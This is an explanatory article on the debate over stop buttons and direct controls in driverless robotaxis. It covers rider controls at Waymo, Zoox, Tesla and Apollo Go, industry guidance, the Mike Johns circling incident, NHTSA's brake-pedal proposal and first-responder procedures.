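# Should driverless vehicles have a stop button that people can operate?

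## Asking a vehicle to stop, braking it and driving it

A driverless vehicle is a road vehicle that drives itself while nobody on board has the job of driving or supervising. Engineers call its driving hardware and software an automated driving system, or ADS. Each ADS works only in the conditions it was built for, such as certain cities, speeds and weather. Most driverless vehicles open to the public are robotaxis, which belong to a fleet and carry paying or invited passengers. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs robotaxis in San Francisco and other American cities. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, had given more than 20 million rides by February 2026, according to Dubai Taxi Company, which offers Apollo Go cars in Dubai.

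Many robotaxis still have a steering wheel that nobody uses, but some of the newest have none. Amazon's Zoox began charging passengers in Las Vegas in August 2026 for rides in a vehicle with "no human controls", Axios reported in *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). Tesla opened its Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, to the public in Texas on 4 September 2026, EVwire reported. Both vehicles do have something a passenger can press.

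People disagree about how much control passengers should have over a driverless vehicle. Some think passengers should be able to order a stop and leave the vehicle to carry it out. Others want people to keep controls that act directly on the brakes and steering, and others would give passengers no power over the vehicle's motion. Much of this disagreement is easy to miss because people use "stop button" for quite different devices, including some that do not stop the vehicle.

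### Who is driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 0 a person does all the sustained driving, perhaps with warnings or momentary automatic emergency braking. A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature handles both. At both levels the person remains the driver and must watch the road throughout. From Level 3 upwards an automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving while it is switched on. A Level 3 system still needs someone in the driver's seat to respond to a takeover request, which is a signal to resume driving. A Level 4 system can handle a trip that cannot or should not continue without that person's help, by bringing the vehicle to a stable, stopped state called the minimal risk condition. A Level 5 system can do the same wherever and whenever a human driver could manage.

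In *Comparing Robotaxis*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith draws the line between Levels 3 and 4 at this point and notes that Waymo and Baidu both classify their systems as Level 4. *Exploring User Needs in Fully Driverless Robotaxis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also puts such robotaxis at Level 4, which allows them to run without a safety driver on board.

The question of a stop button hardly comes up in a car with a supervising driver, because a licensed person sits at the brake pedal. The concern there is whether that person is paying attention. The passenger in a driverless vehicle may be a teenager, drunk or asleep, and in a Zoox may be facing backwards. Any control this passenger gets is a new power that somebody has to decide to give them, rather than one carried over from the driver's job.

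### Three different powers

A stop request is an instruction to the ADS. The button or screen sends a message to the vehicle's computer, in some services through a phone app or a member of staff, and the ADS then steers and brakes with the same sensors and software that it uses for the rest of the trip. The ADS determines where to stop and can delay the stop, for example until the vehicle is clear of a junction. The passenger only has to find the control and decide that they want the vehicle to stop. However, the request relies on the ADS to carry it out, so it may not work if the passenger is pressing the button because the ADS is malfunctioning.

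A direct brake control applies the brakes whatever the ADS is doing. Its signal may pass through electronics on the way to the braking system, as the brake pedal's does in many ordinary modern cars, but the driving software cannot block or delay it. The person using it doesn't need to know how to drive, but they do need judgement, since nothing else will check whether a lorry is close behind or whether the vehicle is on a level crossing. Brakes alone also cannot move a vehicle out of its lane. The small automated shuttles that the Swiss PostBus company ran in 2016 had something similar. According to Swiss Post, the safety drivers on board, who were trained staff and not passengers, could apply the emergency brakes by pressing either of two buttons.

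In a manual takeover, a person takes over steering, braking and acceleration from the ADS, using manual driving controls (a steering wheel and pedals, or an equivalent). The person carries out the manoeuvre and makes small corrections continuously, whereas the other two controls need only a single press. A designer could make the ADS delay the handover until, for example, the person has both hands on the wheel. The person needs the skill of a licensed driver and must also understand traffic they may not have been watching, which is why researchers measure takeover time, the interval between a takeover request and the person's first driving action.

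In a Swiss bus trial, one employee gives up these powers in stages. The Swiss Federal Roads Office says the safety driver starts behind the wheel, able to drive. In the next stage, the same person moves to the passenger seat and has only an emergency stop, while an operator supervises remotely. In the last stage, the attendant on board informs and assists passengers, and the remote operator does all the monitoring.

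People can still take over the driving in some driverless fleets, but the companies don't let passengers do it. When Apollo Go's ADS needs help, Smith writes, a remote driver in Baidu's Wuhan support centre steers, brakes and accelerates the car with vehicle-like controls. Waymo says that its staff provide only remote assistance, which means they advise the ADS or speak to passengers but don't steer the vehicle. The Cybercab has a kind of joystick on its touchscreen, which Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* describes as an emergency control for first responders, who must call Tesla and show a badge to unlock it. In a Waymo with a steering wheel, the ride stops if a passenger touches the wheel or sits in the driver's seat, according to PYMNTS's *A New Kind of Uber*.

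### From the press to the standstill

A vehicle that obeys a stop request can make either a pull-over stop or an in-lane stop. In a pull-over stop, it leaves the traffic lanes and halts at the kerb, on the shoulder or somewhere similar. In an in-lane stop, it brakes under control and halts in the lane it was travelling in, where other traffic may run into it.

Stopping in a traffic lane and stopping clear of traffic can both count as reaching a minimal risk condition. Smith says the standard example was always a stop on the shoulder or elsewhere outside an active lane, but that the concept has since become "rather hopelessly confused". If a robotaxi simply pauses in live traffic to wait for remote help, in a way that a human driver would not, he thinks it arguably belongs at Level 3. The looser usage is still common. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic signals in December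 2025, Waymo's cars halted where they were, and China Daily reported this as a built-in "minimum risk condition". A vehicle that has reached its minimal risk condition may therefore still be in the way.

One of the most detailed public accounts of what happens between the press and the standstill is also one of the oldest. In May 2014 Google showed a small prototype car without a steering wheel or pedals, and the same month it made the first filing for a patent on the controls that would replace them. Nemec, Aula and colleagues (2016), in *Autonomous vehicles*, the patent that resulted, describe a console with a dual-purpose button and a separate emergency stop. (A patent sets out what a company wants to protect, so the timings below are design examples and not measurements from the road.)

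The dual-purpose button does nothing while a door is open or a seat belt is unbuckled. Once everyone is ready, pressing it starts the trip. After that the same button becomes the pull-over button, with its display changing to match. Suppose a passenger now presses it in a city street:

1. The computer may start a countdown, during which a second press cancels the request.
2. When the countdown ends, the computer looks for an open space in which to pull over.
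3. If it finds none within a short time, with ten seconds as the example, it may stop in the current lane or as far to the right as it can get, changing lanes if it has to.
4. It does not do this in an unsafe location, such as an intersection, a railway track or a busy roadway. There it drives on and keeps looking.
5. If necessary, the vehicle simply stops in the middle of a lane.

At 25 miles per hour a car covers about 110 metres in ten seconds, so even this fairly prompt design could carry a passenger well down the street before it stopped searching for a space. More importantly, the same press can lead to a pull-over stop or an in-lane stop, and the passenger cannot tell beforehand which it will be.

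The emergency stop is for people who cannot wait. Nemec and colleagues suggest making it red, labelling it "STOP NOW--EMERGENCY", putting it under a flip-up cover and having passengers pull it upwards, to prevent accidental use. The vehicle would then stop in about three seconds, depending on its speed, its brakes and how close the vehicle behind is. From 25 miles per hour, stopping in three seconds takes firm but ordinary braking over about 17 metres. From 65 miles per hour, it would take nearly all the grip that tyres have on a dry road. Afterwards the car would tell the passenger that help was coming, either from the company's staff or from an emergency call centre. It would not start another trip without the staff's help, and might not start one at all.

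The red button sends a stop request to the vehicle's computer, which works out the braking and can take the traffic behind into account. Google's design had a non-urgent stop request and an urgent one, but no direct brake control. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, kept the distinction in a later patent application, also titled *Autonomous vehicles* (Nemec, Aula and colleagues, 2021). The application claims a method of setting the time allowed for stopping according to which of the two buttons the passenger used. It also claims stopping in a lane with the hazard lights on.

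Real stops can take much longer than the patent's examples. On his Waymo rides in early 2025, Smith sometimes rode for several minutes and several blocks after asking to end the trip before he could get out. These are one passenger's impressions, but they suggest that the car was passing up worse places to stop while it searched for a good one.

### What riders can press today

On the three American services, riders normally end a ride early by tapping "Pull Over" on a screen. Waymo riders can do this in the phone app or in the car. Waymo's *In-car features* lists the in-car option under "cabin preferences", with settings such as temperature and legroom, which seems a strange place for it. Another version of the same help page puts the button on the passenger screen itself. After the tap, the car looks for a safe spot unless the rider cancels, and a support agent may call to check that everything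 is all right. Agents can also order the pull-over themselves, as Smith found when he tried it.

Tesla offers the same request on the Cybercab's touchscreen and in its app. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) says the vehicle will stop at the side of the road as soon as safely possible, though this may take longer on a highway, and that a support agent may then speak to riders through the cabin speakers. Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025) says that after a rider taps the button, the vehicle pulls over only once staff have confirmed the request with the riders over its audio and conditions are safe.

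The labels on the physical buttons in driverless vehicles do not make clear to a frightened passenger which ones slow the vehicle down. The Emergency Call Button above each row of seats in a Zoox opens a call to Zoox's support staff, who can ask the vehicle to pull over or bring in first responders. The button does not stop the vehicle by itself, and Zoox points out that it does not call 911. The Cybercab has a button marked STOP between its dome lights. Tesla reserves it for emergencies, but it sends a pull-over request, much like the one on the screen, and calls support. In the robotaxi trials of MOIA, a German ride service, riders have a red "SOS/Stop" button, which MOIA's *In urgent cases, you can reach the fleet control center* describes as connecting them to the control centre.

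None of the three companies gives riders a button that stops the car in its lane. Tesla's early robotaxi service had one, but only for the employee riding along as safety monitor. Not Tesla App's *First Look at Tesla's Robotaxi App and Its Features* showed that riders got Pull Over and Support buttons instead. Teslarati reported that a monitor in Austin pressed "Stop in Lane" when the car seemed confused by a delivery truck parking in front of it.

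Cybercab riders have a door lever instead. Tesla tells passengers who are in imminent danger, or whose pull-over request has had no effect, to pull the lever firmly and completely upwards. This releases the door mechanically, and the vehicle ends the trip and stops in its lane as soon as it safely can. A light pull does not stop the ride. At highway speed, the vehicle may pull over instead even after a full pull, so the ADS still controls how it stops here too. Tesla warns that ending a trip improperly can cause serious injury or death. The lever is the closest thing in current American fleets to Google's emergency stop.

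It is hard to find any stop control for Apollo Go. Smith could change his destination in the app, but the cars appeared to drop passengers off only at fixed points, and he saw no way to make one stop early. He did not try asking a support agent. The in-car help menu offered general support or "SOS". In Dubai, the taxi company tells riders that an emergency button in the car reaches the police and that they can phone customer service, but it mentions no stop button. Baidu's English-language safety page for Apollo Go, *People want safer, accident-free urban mobility*, does not describe any rider controls. This evidence is thin, and the Chinese app or newer cars may well offer more.

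A call button is also useful only if somebody answers. During a mass breakdown of Apollo Go cars in Wuhan, a passenger named Lu spent nearly two hours in a car that had stopped in the middle of an elevated ring road, with trucks passing on both sides. He told City News Service (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*) that his calls to the number on the rear-seat screen kept getting disconnected, and that he eventually called the police. A stop button would not have helped him, because the car had already stopped.

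## The case for a passenger stop button

People who favour a stop button are usually thinking of a moving vehicle that a passenger has reason to stop, the opposite of Lu's breakdown in Wuhan. They would let passengers request a stop at any point in the trip.

Two industry groups have made this case in some detail. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium published the two-page *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* in 2019, and the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) published the 13-page *AVSC Best Practice for Passenger-Initiated Emergency Trip Interruption* in 2020. AVSC is a programme of an affiliate of SAE International, which defines the levels of driving automation. Both documents are voluntary guidance and cover only fleets that carry passengers without a driver.

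### Dangers that only a passenger notices

The argument has four steps:

1. Some dangers start inside the cabin, and the ADS's sensors and software miss some of those outside it.
2. A passenger may be the only person who notices such a danger in time.
3. Asking for a stop takes no driving skill.
4. The ADS still does the steering and braking, so the passenger cannot botch the manoeuvre.

The 2019 paper gives examples of emergencies such as a fire in the cabin, one passenger threatening another with violence, a bridge collapse and an earthquake. A human driver would smell the smoke or hear the shouting, but an automated driving system (ADS) mostly monitors the road. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium notes that a vehicle with suitable cabin sensors might detect trouble and stop by itself, perhaps with help from staff on an audio or video link.

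Robotaxis already have interior cameras, but staff cannot always tell from them what is wrong. Emergency services in Austin received 99 calls about sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026). When the remote assistant cannot tell whether the passenger is breathing, dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack, although only about 3% of these calls end with a trip to hospital. Somebody in the next seat could usually tell at once. A passenger who is alone and unconscious cannot press a button, so cameras and staff matter more for them.

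TRL, a British transport research organisation, assessed how easily something else could take over each duty of a driver in a passenger service. Its *Driver Duties in Automated Passenger Services* rates 23% of the duties as challenging to replace and another 9% as impossible. These harder duties include recognising that a problem with a passenger, or outside the vehicle, means the vehicle needs to stop.

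Some dangers outside the vehicle are more ordinary than a collapsing bridge. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* describes two recalls that involved such dangers. Zoox recalled more than a hundred vehicles in July 2026 because they failed to identify smoke, and one had driven into an active emergency. Waymo had issued a recall a few months earlier after several of its cars drove into flooded streets. Passengers can see water across the road and want to stop without understanding the software.

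Passengers may not get much warning. *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026) reports that Elliot Slade was about five minutes into a Waymo ride on Highway 101, near San Francisco, when the car came to a construction zone. He said it went through the cones and immediately sped up. A stop button would have had to work quickly to help him much.

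A blind passenger who smells burning can ask for a stop just as well as a licensed driver can. If the passenger is wrong about the danger, the vehicle stops unnecessarily, which can still be dangerous on a fast road, but the button does not let them swerve into another lane.

Someone who believes that an ADS drives perfectly could still accept this argument. Edward Straub, AVSC's executive director, seems to have been close to that view in WardsAuto's *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). He expected fleet vehicles to handle driving problems and their own internal faults, but wrote that passengers might still need to interrupt a trip for emergencies "completely unrelated" to how well the ADS drives. He compared them to people in a lift, who do not supervise the machinery but can stop it or call for help.

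### How an emergency stop should work

The 2019 paper recommends that every driverless vehicle used for paid rides have an emergency stop that is "reasonably accessible and always available". Passengers decide what counts as an emergency.

After a passenger presses the button, the ADS first looks for a place to stop outside the traffic lanes that it can use immediately. If there isn't one, it makes a controlled stop in its lane. It could then switch on its hazard lights and stay put until, for example, the fleet operator authorises it to move. The consortium also wants a way to hold the vehicle still for a long time even if it loses power. It suggests warning passengers, by text or voice, that other vehicles may be passing close by.

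The word "immediately" in the consortium's rule matters because Waymo's Pull Over button works to a different standard. Waymo told California's regulator in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) that the car puts safety first when choosing a spot, but also considers parking laws, ride quality and effects on the neighbourhood such as congestion. It uses the same approach for ordinary drop-offs and for reaching a minimal risk condition. This makes sense for a passenger who has changed their plans, but if a seat is on fire, getting out quickly matters more than parking legally. Under the consortium's rule, the ADS would stop searching for a spot much sooner.

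A passenger who presses a button and notices no response may assume that it is broken. The consortium therefore recommends immediate feedback. The vehicle could begin to slow at once, or a voice could announce that it is about to stop. Waymo's button already gives an audible and visible confirmation.

Waymo riders can cancel an ordinary pull-over. It is less clear whether passengers should be able to cancel an emergency stop, and the consortium left this for further research. Cancelling would help if someone pressed the button by accident on a fast road. But if one passenger is attacking another, the attacker could cancel the stop to keep the car moving.

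The consortium's advice on accessibility is in tension with its advice on misuse. The consortium tells developers to consider passengers whose disabilities might prevent them from operating the control, but it also suggests discouraging unnecessary stops through warning labels, a control that takes two separate motions, or the control's placement. Google's flip-up cover and upward pull would be a good deterrent but a nuisance for someone with weak hands. A smooth touchscreen is easy to press but hard to find without sight. Waymo regularly tests its phone apps with screen readers, which gives blind riders another way to reach the button. The consortium also asked for research on which deterrents work best.

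### A stop or a call

In a press release, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (2020) recommends that every fleet vehicle have an emergency stop feature, an emergency call feature or both, so a vehicle with only the call feature would meet the recommendation. The emergency stop lets a passenger bring the vehicle to a controlled stop, after which fleet staff may restart it. The emergency call connects the passenger to fleet staff, who can reroute the vehicle or direct it to pull over. The consortium also says these features should be noticeably different from the controls for everyday changes, such as stopping to pick up a friend.

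A company can therefore follow AVSC's advice with a call button alone. The 2019 paper allowed other ways to start an emergency stop only in addition to the passenger's own control. AVSC admits in its summary of the best practice that the industry had not agreed on how to balance passengers' control against unexpected effects in traffic, so "or both" may well have been a compromise.

A call is useful because a member of staff can question the passenger, look through the cameras and choose something better than stopping. If strangers outside are threatening the passengers, for example, stopping could be the wrong thing to do. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* reports Waymo's reply that riders can call 911 through its app, which also alerts its support staff, or change their destination.

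Calling support staff takes time. Waymo says its staff typically answer calls and chats within 60 seconds. A car travelling at 25 miles per hour covers about 670 metres in that time, and the conversation may only just have begun. A passenger who is frightened of someone may also be unable to speak freely in front of that person.

Waymo has added a prompt to its in-car screen that makes it easier for riders to report an urgent need for support. Huneycutt (2026) noted the change in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, which approved the company's updated safety plan on behalf of the California Public Utilities Commission. The prompt should save some time, but riders still have to contact support.

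Getting an answer doesn't guarantee help either. During the Wuhan breakdown, another passenger saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive in five minutes. Nobody came, so the passenger pressed the SOS button and heard that staff were on their way. The passenger eventually opened the door and got out alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026).

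### Consent to the ride

Passengers may also want to get out when they are not in danger. They may feel sick, dislike where the car is going, or have quarrelled with the person next to them. In an ordinary taxi they would ask the driver to let them out. The argument from consent is that passengers agree to let the company carry them and can withdraw that agreement during the ride. If the company then keeps driving longer than it needs to, it is carrying them against their will.

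Waymo accepts this, at least publicly. Some passengers claimed that they got out of a Waymo only after threatening to go live on social media. The company disputed their account and told The Daily Dot that riders "always have the ability to pause their ride and exit the vehicle". It said that these passengers had pressed a button that made the car pull over beside a pavement on a 30 mph road, and that pulling the door handle twice would have let them out.

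The argument from consent supports a different control from the emergency stop that the 2019 consortium described. The consortium presumes that any use of its stop outside an emergency is misuse or abuse. If the case rests on consent, a passenger needs no good reason to stop, so covers and warning labels would be inappropriate. A passenger who simply wants to leave can wait for a proper kerb, and an ordinary Pull Over button suits them, provided that it works every time and nobody can refuse the request. Zoox's rule that staff must first confirm the request with the riders is harmless if staff only check that the press was deliberate, but it would be a real problem if they could refuse.

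The argument also applies to everyone on board, including those who did not book the ride. A button on the in-car screen is better for them than one in the account holder's phone app. If one passenger wants to leave and another wants to continue, the car can stop, let the first one out and drive on.

Consent gives passengers a right to leave a driverless vehicle as soon as is reasonably practical, which is enough to rule out a vehicle that ignores them until it reaches the destination. An obvious objection is that people on trains and aeroplanes accept that they can't get off whenever they like. Supporters can answer that a train has nowhere to let one passenger off between stations, while a car in a city is rarely far from a kerb. This reply makes the right depend on the road, since a passenger on a long bridge or a motorway may have to wait for some time.

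### Mike Johns in the car park

In mid-December 2024 Mike Johns, an AI consultant from the Los Angeles area, took a Waymo from Scottsdale, Arizona, to catch a flight home from Phoenix. The car circled a car park, eight times by his count. "I got my seat belt on. I can't get out of the car," he says in the video he posted. Within weeks, more than two million people had watched or reacted to it. Many news reports described him as trapped, though it is harder to establish what actually happened.

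Bacon reported for CNN, in *Waymo passenger nearly misses his flight after car drives in circles*, that Waymo's staff called Johns through the car's speakers without his asking for help, because they had received a notification of a possible "routing issue". The agent said she could not control the car and asked him to use his app, which annoyed him. He told Lake (2025), in *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control*, that "this problem is between you and the car, not my phone". The agent then said she was trying to pull the car over, and two screens in the car showed messages that it was pausing the ride and finding a spot.

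Waymo said Johns lost about five minutes before the car drove him to his destination (*Los Angeles man is trapped in circling Waymo on way to airport*, Los Angeles Times, 2025). The company also said it had since fixed the software glitch and had not charged him. Johns put the delay at five to seven minutes. He caught his flight, and the newspaper corrected an earlier report that he had missed it.

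The reports disagree about who ended the circling. Perez and Fioresi write in *Man nearly misses flight as self-driving Waymo taxi drives around parking lot* that the Waymo agent did. ABC13 reports in *Man's ride to airport takes turn after Waymo gets stuck* (2025) that Johns worked out a fix himself.

Nobody has established that Johns pressed the Pull Over button, the stop control he had. Ars Technica's *I'm getting dizzy* says it is unclear from the video whether he tried it. The Autopian's *Man Claims To Have Been Trapped In A Circling Waymo* states that he had not, and points out that the agent does stop the car at the end of the video. Some commentators have used the case as an example of a stop button that failed, but the evidence does not show that.

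Still, the case is some evidence that passengers need a more obvious control. Johns worked in technology and had ridden in a Waymo before, yet he told ABC13 he had wondered whether he would have to jump into the driver's seat. He probably overlooked Pull Over, and if so, a button that every passenger can recognise would have been useful.

### When the ADS is at fault

If Johns had tapped Pull Over on the first lap, his request would have gone to the same ADS that was circling the car park, and the ADS would have started looking for a spot. The agent's attempt to pull the car over seems to have led to the same search, and the car did not stop at once. Johns's own tap might have worked sooner, but the car might just as well have kept circling during the search.

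This dependence on the ADS matters more in some emergencies than in others. A fight in the back seat is unrelated to faults in the driving software, so the ADS will almost certainly be able to stop the car. If a passenger presses the button because the car is driving strangely, the ADS is much more likely to be unable to stop it. Straub and his colleagues argued mainly from emergencies unrelated to the software, but much of the public's interest in stop buttons is probably about cars that drive strangely.

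Even then, much depends on what has gone wrong. If the ADS has failed to recognise smoke or a flooded street, it can usually still steer and brake, and pressing the button gives it the information it lacked. If the fault is in choosing a route, as Waymo's agent suggested in Johns's case, the car can still brake but may have trouble reaching a parking space. The 2019 consortium's rule would have helped here, because a vehicle stops in its path if it has nowhere suitable to pull over immediately, and stopping requires no route. At walking pace in a car park, such a stop would have been close to harmless.

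Smiley argues in *Going in circles* that riders need a way to stop the car and get out even without an internet connection, so the in-car buttons should use wiring or a local wireless signal. She assumed that Johns's buttons had failed, but her argument holds even if they had not. A tap in a phone app normally needs a mobile signal, and a request that staff must confirm needs both a connection and a free member of staff. When a whole fleet breaks down, many passengers will want help at once, and both may be in short supply. A button that sends its request directly to the vehicle's own computer, as in Google's patent, avoids this problem at little cost.

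That leaves faults in the driving computer, or in the software that turns its decisions into steering and braking. Designers usually reply that the vehicle should deal with these without waiting for a passenger. Waymo tells riders that its ADS will pull over, or stop in the road if necessary, when it determines that this is the safest course. Remote monitoring provides a second check. It worked for Johns to the extent that Waymo's staff contacted him before he contacted them, but the car was still circling when they did. An ADS can also stop itself only for faults that it detects, and a car that keeps driving incorrectly may not have detected any.

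A designer could go further and connect the button to a second, simpler computer that only brakes the vehicle within its lane, so that the button would still work if the main computer failed. This stop would have much the same drawbacks as a direct brake control, because the second computer might have no way to check the surroundings. Making the button more independent of the ADS also makes the ADS less able to keep an untrained passenger from causing a crash.

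## The case for controls that act directly on the vehicle

A brake that bypasses the ADS operates without the ADS's data on surrounding traffic. People who want direct controls accept this drawback because they think it is worse to have a vehicle that nobody on the scene can stop, hold still or move when its software fails. Many of them have passengers in mind less than police officers and firefighters, who have training and often reach the vehicle after it has stopped.

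### When the software is the problem

Many factory machines have an emergency stop that works independently of the program that runs the machine. Engineers build it this way because the program may be causing the emergency. Supporters of direct controls want driverless vehicles to have a stop button that works the same way.

The argument for direct controls doesn't depend on the automated driving system (ADS) failing often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that passengers make a million stop requests, 10,000 of them in vehicles whose ADS is malfunctioning. If a malfunctioning ADS fails to act on one request in ten and a working one fails to act on one in 10,000, about 1,100 requests fail, 1,000 of them in malfunctioning vehicles. A company that tested the button only on ordinary trips would find it almost perfectly reliable, but a passenger in a malfunctioning vehicle would face a 10% chance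 that it did nothing. The real rates may be very different, and if even a malfunctioning ADS nearly always responds to stop requests, direct controls add little.

An ADS can also need stopping when it is in working order but misinterprets what is in front of it. The *Statement for the Record* of the Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, a federation of American transport unions, gives an example from 2023. A driverless car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, drove into a firefighting scene in San Francisco, and firefighters smashed its front window to stop it.

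There may also be nobody on board to press a button, because robotaxis often travel empty between trips. Only the company's staff or someone outside the vehicle can intervene then. The Zoox that drove into a smoke-filled emergency scene before the company's July 2026 recall was empty, according to the Transport Workers Union's *Transportation Technology Newsletter*.

### What state officials and unions want

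The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, proposed in June 2026 to stop requiring a brake pedal in vehicles that nobody is ever meant to drive. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA) objected. Its members run driver licensing, vehicle registration and vehicle safety enforcement in the United States and Canada. In its comment of 26 August, AAMVA (2026) makes four requests:

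- Vehicles should keep manual controls for the main brakes and the parking brake, which passengers and first responders could use in an emergency.
- In an emergency, those manual controls should take priority.
- NHTSA should work out how a passenger's stop control and the vehicle's own braking system will function together, and put off the rule change until it has done so.
- Anyone who operates a vehicle remotely should hold a suitable driving credential.

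The request about passengers' stop controls addresses a gap, because NHTSA wrote that it was "taking no position at this time" on how a passenger should be able to order a stop or how the automated driving system should respond. One company could therefore fit a button that stops the car in its lane, while another fits one that only calls staff. AAMVA thinks this kind of inconsistency would put the public at serious risk.

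AAMVA's argument for a brake control is stronger for emergency crews than for passengers. AAMVA points out that first responders have always used a vehicle's own controls to handle it safely, and it worries most about vehicles that have stopped working. However, its two-page comment contains no example of a crew that needed a driverless vehicle's brake pedal, nor does it cover what an untrained passenger might do with one on a motorway. A pedal would also meet only part of a crew's needs, because it can hold a vehicle still but cannot move it. Federal safety standards do not require a steering wheel either, as NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, noted in Transport Topics' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* (2026).

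On the same day, the Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO (2026) asked NHTSA to withdraw the proposal. It wants enforceable federal standards that driverless vehicles must meet before they go into service, but it did not ask for a pedal, a stop button or any other particular control. It also says that some services, including public transport, will always need a human operator on board. Requiring an operator would keep direct control with trained staff, as on the early Swiss shuttles. It would also protect the jobs of the federation's members, so the federation has a reason to want it whatever the safety evidence.

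The federation endorsed the comment that one of its members, the Transport Workers Union, filed on the proposal. The union's president, John Samuelsen, says in its newsletter that robotaxis don't belong on the streets if they can't get out of the way of first responders. He is demanding better driving or no driverless vehicles at all, and a brake pedal would not satisfy that demand.

AAMVA and the unions agree mainly that the government should settle how driverless vehicles must drive before manufacturers remove the controls that people use when a vehicle drives badly. NHTSA's pedal proposal is further along than its standards for driving behaviour, which are at an early stage. Transport Topics reports that officials aim to finish the standards before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

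### A stopped vehicle may have to move

On 8 July 2026 NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Vehicles had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency", meaning roughly that the system lacks an ability it needs, even if no part is broken. It rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases, announced meetings with developers by the end of the month and warned that it would use its enforcement powers. The letter named no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) says it was clearly aimed at Waymo, which was then running driverless cars in 11 American cities.

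The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, cites these incidents as a reason to withdraw the pedal proposal. Morrison instead concludes from them that the ADS should keep out of emergency crews' way without help. Crews arriving at an emergency are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off", he told Bloomberg in an interview carried by Transport Topics.

This is a good argument against relying on manual controls, since moving a robotaxi takes a firefighter away from the fire, but it is a weaker argument for removing them. When a robotaxi blocks a fire engine, its ADS has already failed to keep it out of the way, and somebody has to move the vehicle. Better software would make this rarer, but manual driving controls would still be useful when it happened.

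After a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, people had to move more than 60 stranded Waymos, some of which were blocking first responders, according to the Los Angeles Times. On 4 July 2026, the Transport Workers Union says, Waymos ran out of power, blocked streets and trapped public transport vehicles. Mayor Daniel Lurie, who had supported robotaxis, then asked California's regulators to make companies remove stalled vehicles from traffic lanes immediately. He also wanted companies to know where their immobile vehicles are and have a plan for recovering them.

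Smaller versions of this problem occur when a funeral procession or special event changes the usual flow of traffic. Police officials told the Police Executive Research Forum, an American policing research organisation, that driverless vehicles sometimes fail to follow officers' directions and block the road. When this happens, the officer has no driver to direct out of the way.

A stop button or brake pedal can't move a car that is blocking the road. Even a full set of driving controls may not be enough if the battery is flat, as in the July gridlock. The crew then needs a way to release the brakes and steer while they push or tow the car. Lurie's proposal would make the companies responsible for moving their cars, which they could do with their own drivers, tow trucks or better software. That makes sense when a car is blocking a tram, but an ambulance crew with a patient on board may not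 have time to wait for a company's driver.

### How crews take control today

Police officers can drive a Waymo that has a steering wheel, but they need the company's permission. The Culver City Police Department (2024) tells its officers to phone a Waymo hotline or press one of the disengage buttons on the steering wheel, which opens a call to Waymo's staff. The officer identifies themselves and asks the Waymo representative to authorise manual mode. An officer who phones the hotline must also give the car's number plate or location. The officer can drive the car out of the road only after the representative has switched off autonomous mode.

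The call helps stop a passenger or a thief from driving off in the car, but it takes time, and a crew that cannot get through cannot use the steering wheel or pedals. Because the crew needs approval by phone, this is not quite the direct control that AAMVA has in mind.

Waymo's procedures have also changed with its vehicles. In 2019, its Chrysler minivans would not drive themselves with a door open, so Waymo told crews to keep one open until they had cut the power or put the minivan into manual mode with a combination of steering-wheel buttons (9to5Google, 2019). Only some of these minivans had an emergency stop button, so Waymo's 41-page manual gave separate instructions for those with and without one, according to Digital Trends. For the later Jaguar, Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) explains how to disconnect two different batteries, how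 to prevent the car from rolling away and where crews must not cut.

Other companies have different procedures. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* tells crews to assume that the car is in autonomous mode unless its hazard lights are flashing rapidly. A firefighter who half-remembers this might see ordinary hazard lights on another company's car and wrongly assume that it is not in autonomous mode. Crews also need Tesla's help to unlock the Cybercab's joystick. Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) includes instructions for removing the vehicle from the road and reaching its occupants, with separate appendices for three cities. It also tells crews to assume that anyone inside is a rider and not a Zoox contact.

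In Nevada, emergency crews dealing with a Motional robotaxi should first speak to an employee in the front seat or in a car following behind, according to Motional's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026). This is probably the easiest arrangement for a crew, but it gives up much of the saving from having no driver. Kodiak, which makes driverless technology for lorries, lets crews immobilise the lorry by hand while its command centre guides them through each step. They should have a badge number ready when they call, and must tell the centre when they have finished so that it can explain how to release the vehicle.

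Tom Dwiggins, the fire chief of Chandler, Arizona, told the Los Angeles Times that he wants "one standard approach across the board" for immobilising vehicles, opening their doors and contacting remote staff. He said a firefighter on a four-minute response is not going to look up the company and the type of vehicle first.

Training helps, but it doesn't remove the differences between companies. On the web page for its guide, Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 first responders in person, at over 150 agencies. It has also launched a free online course with the Governors Highway Safety Association, and Police1 describes the course as covering Waymo's own vehicles. A crew in a city with three robotaxi companies would have to learn three sets of instructions and remember which set applies to which company's vehicles.

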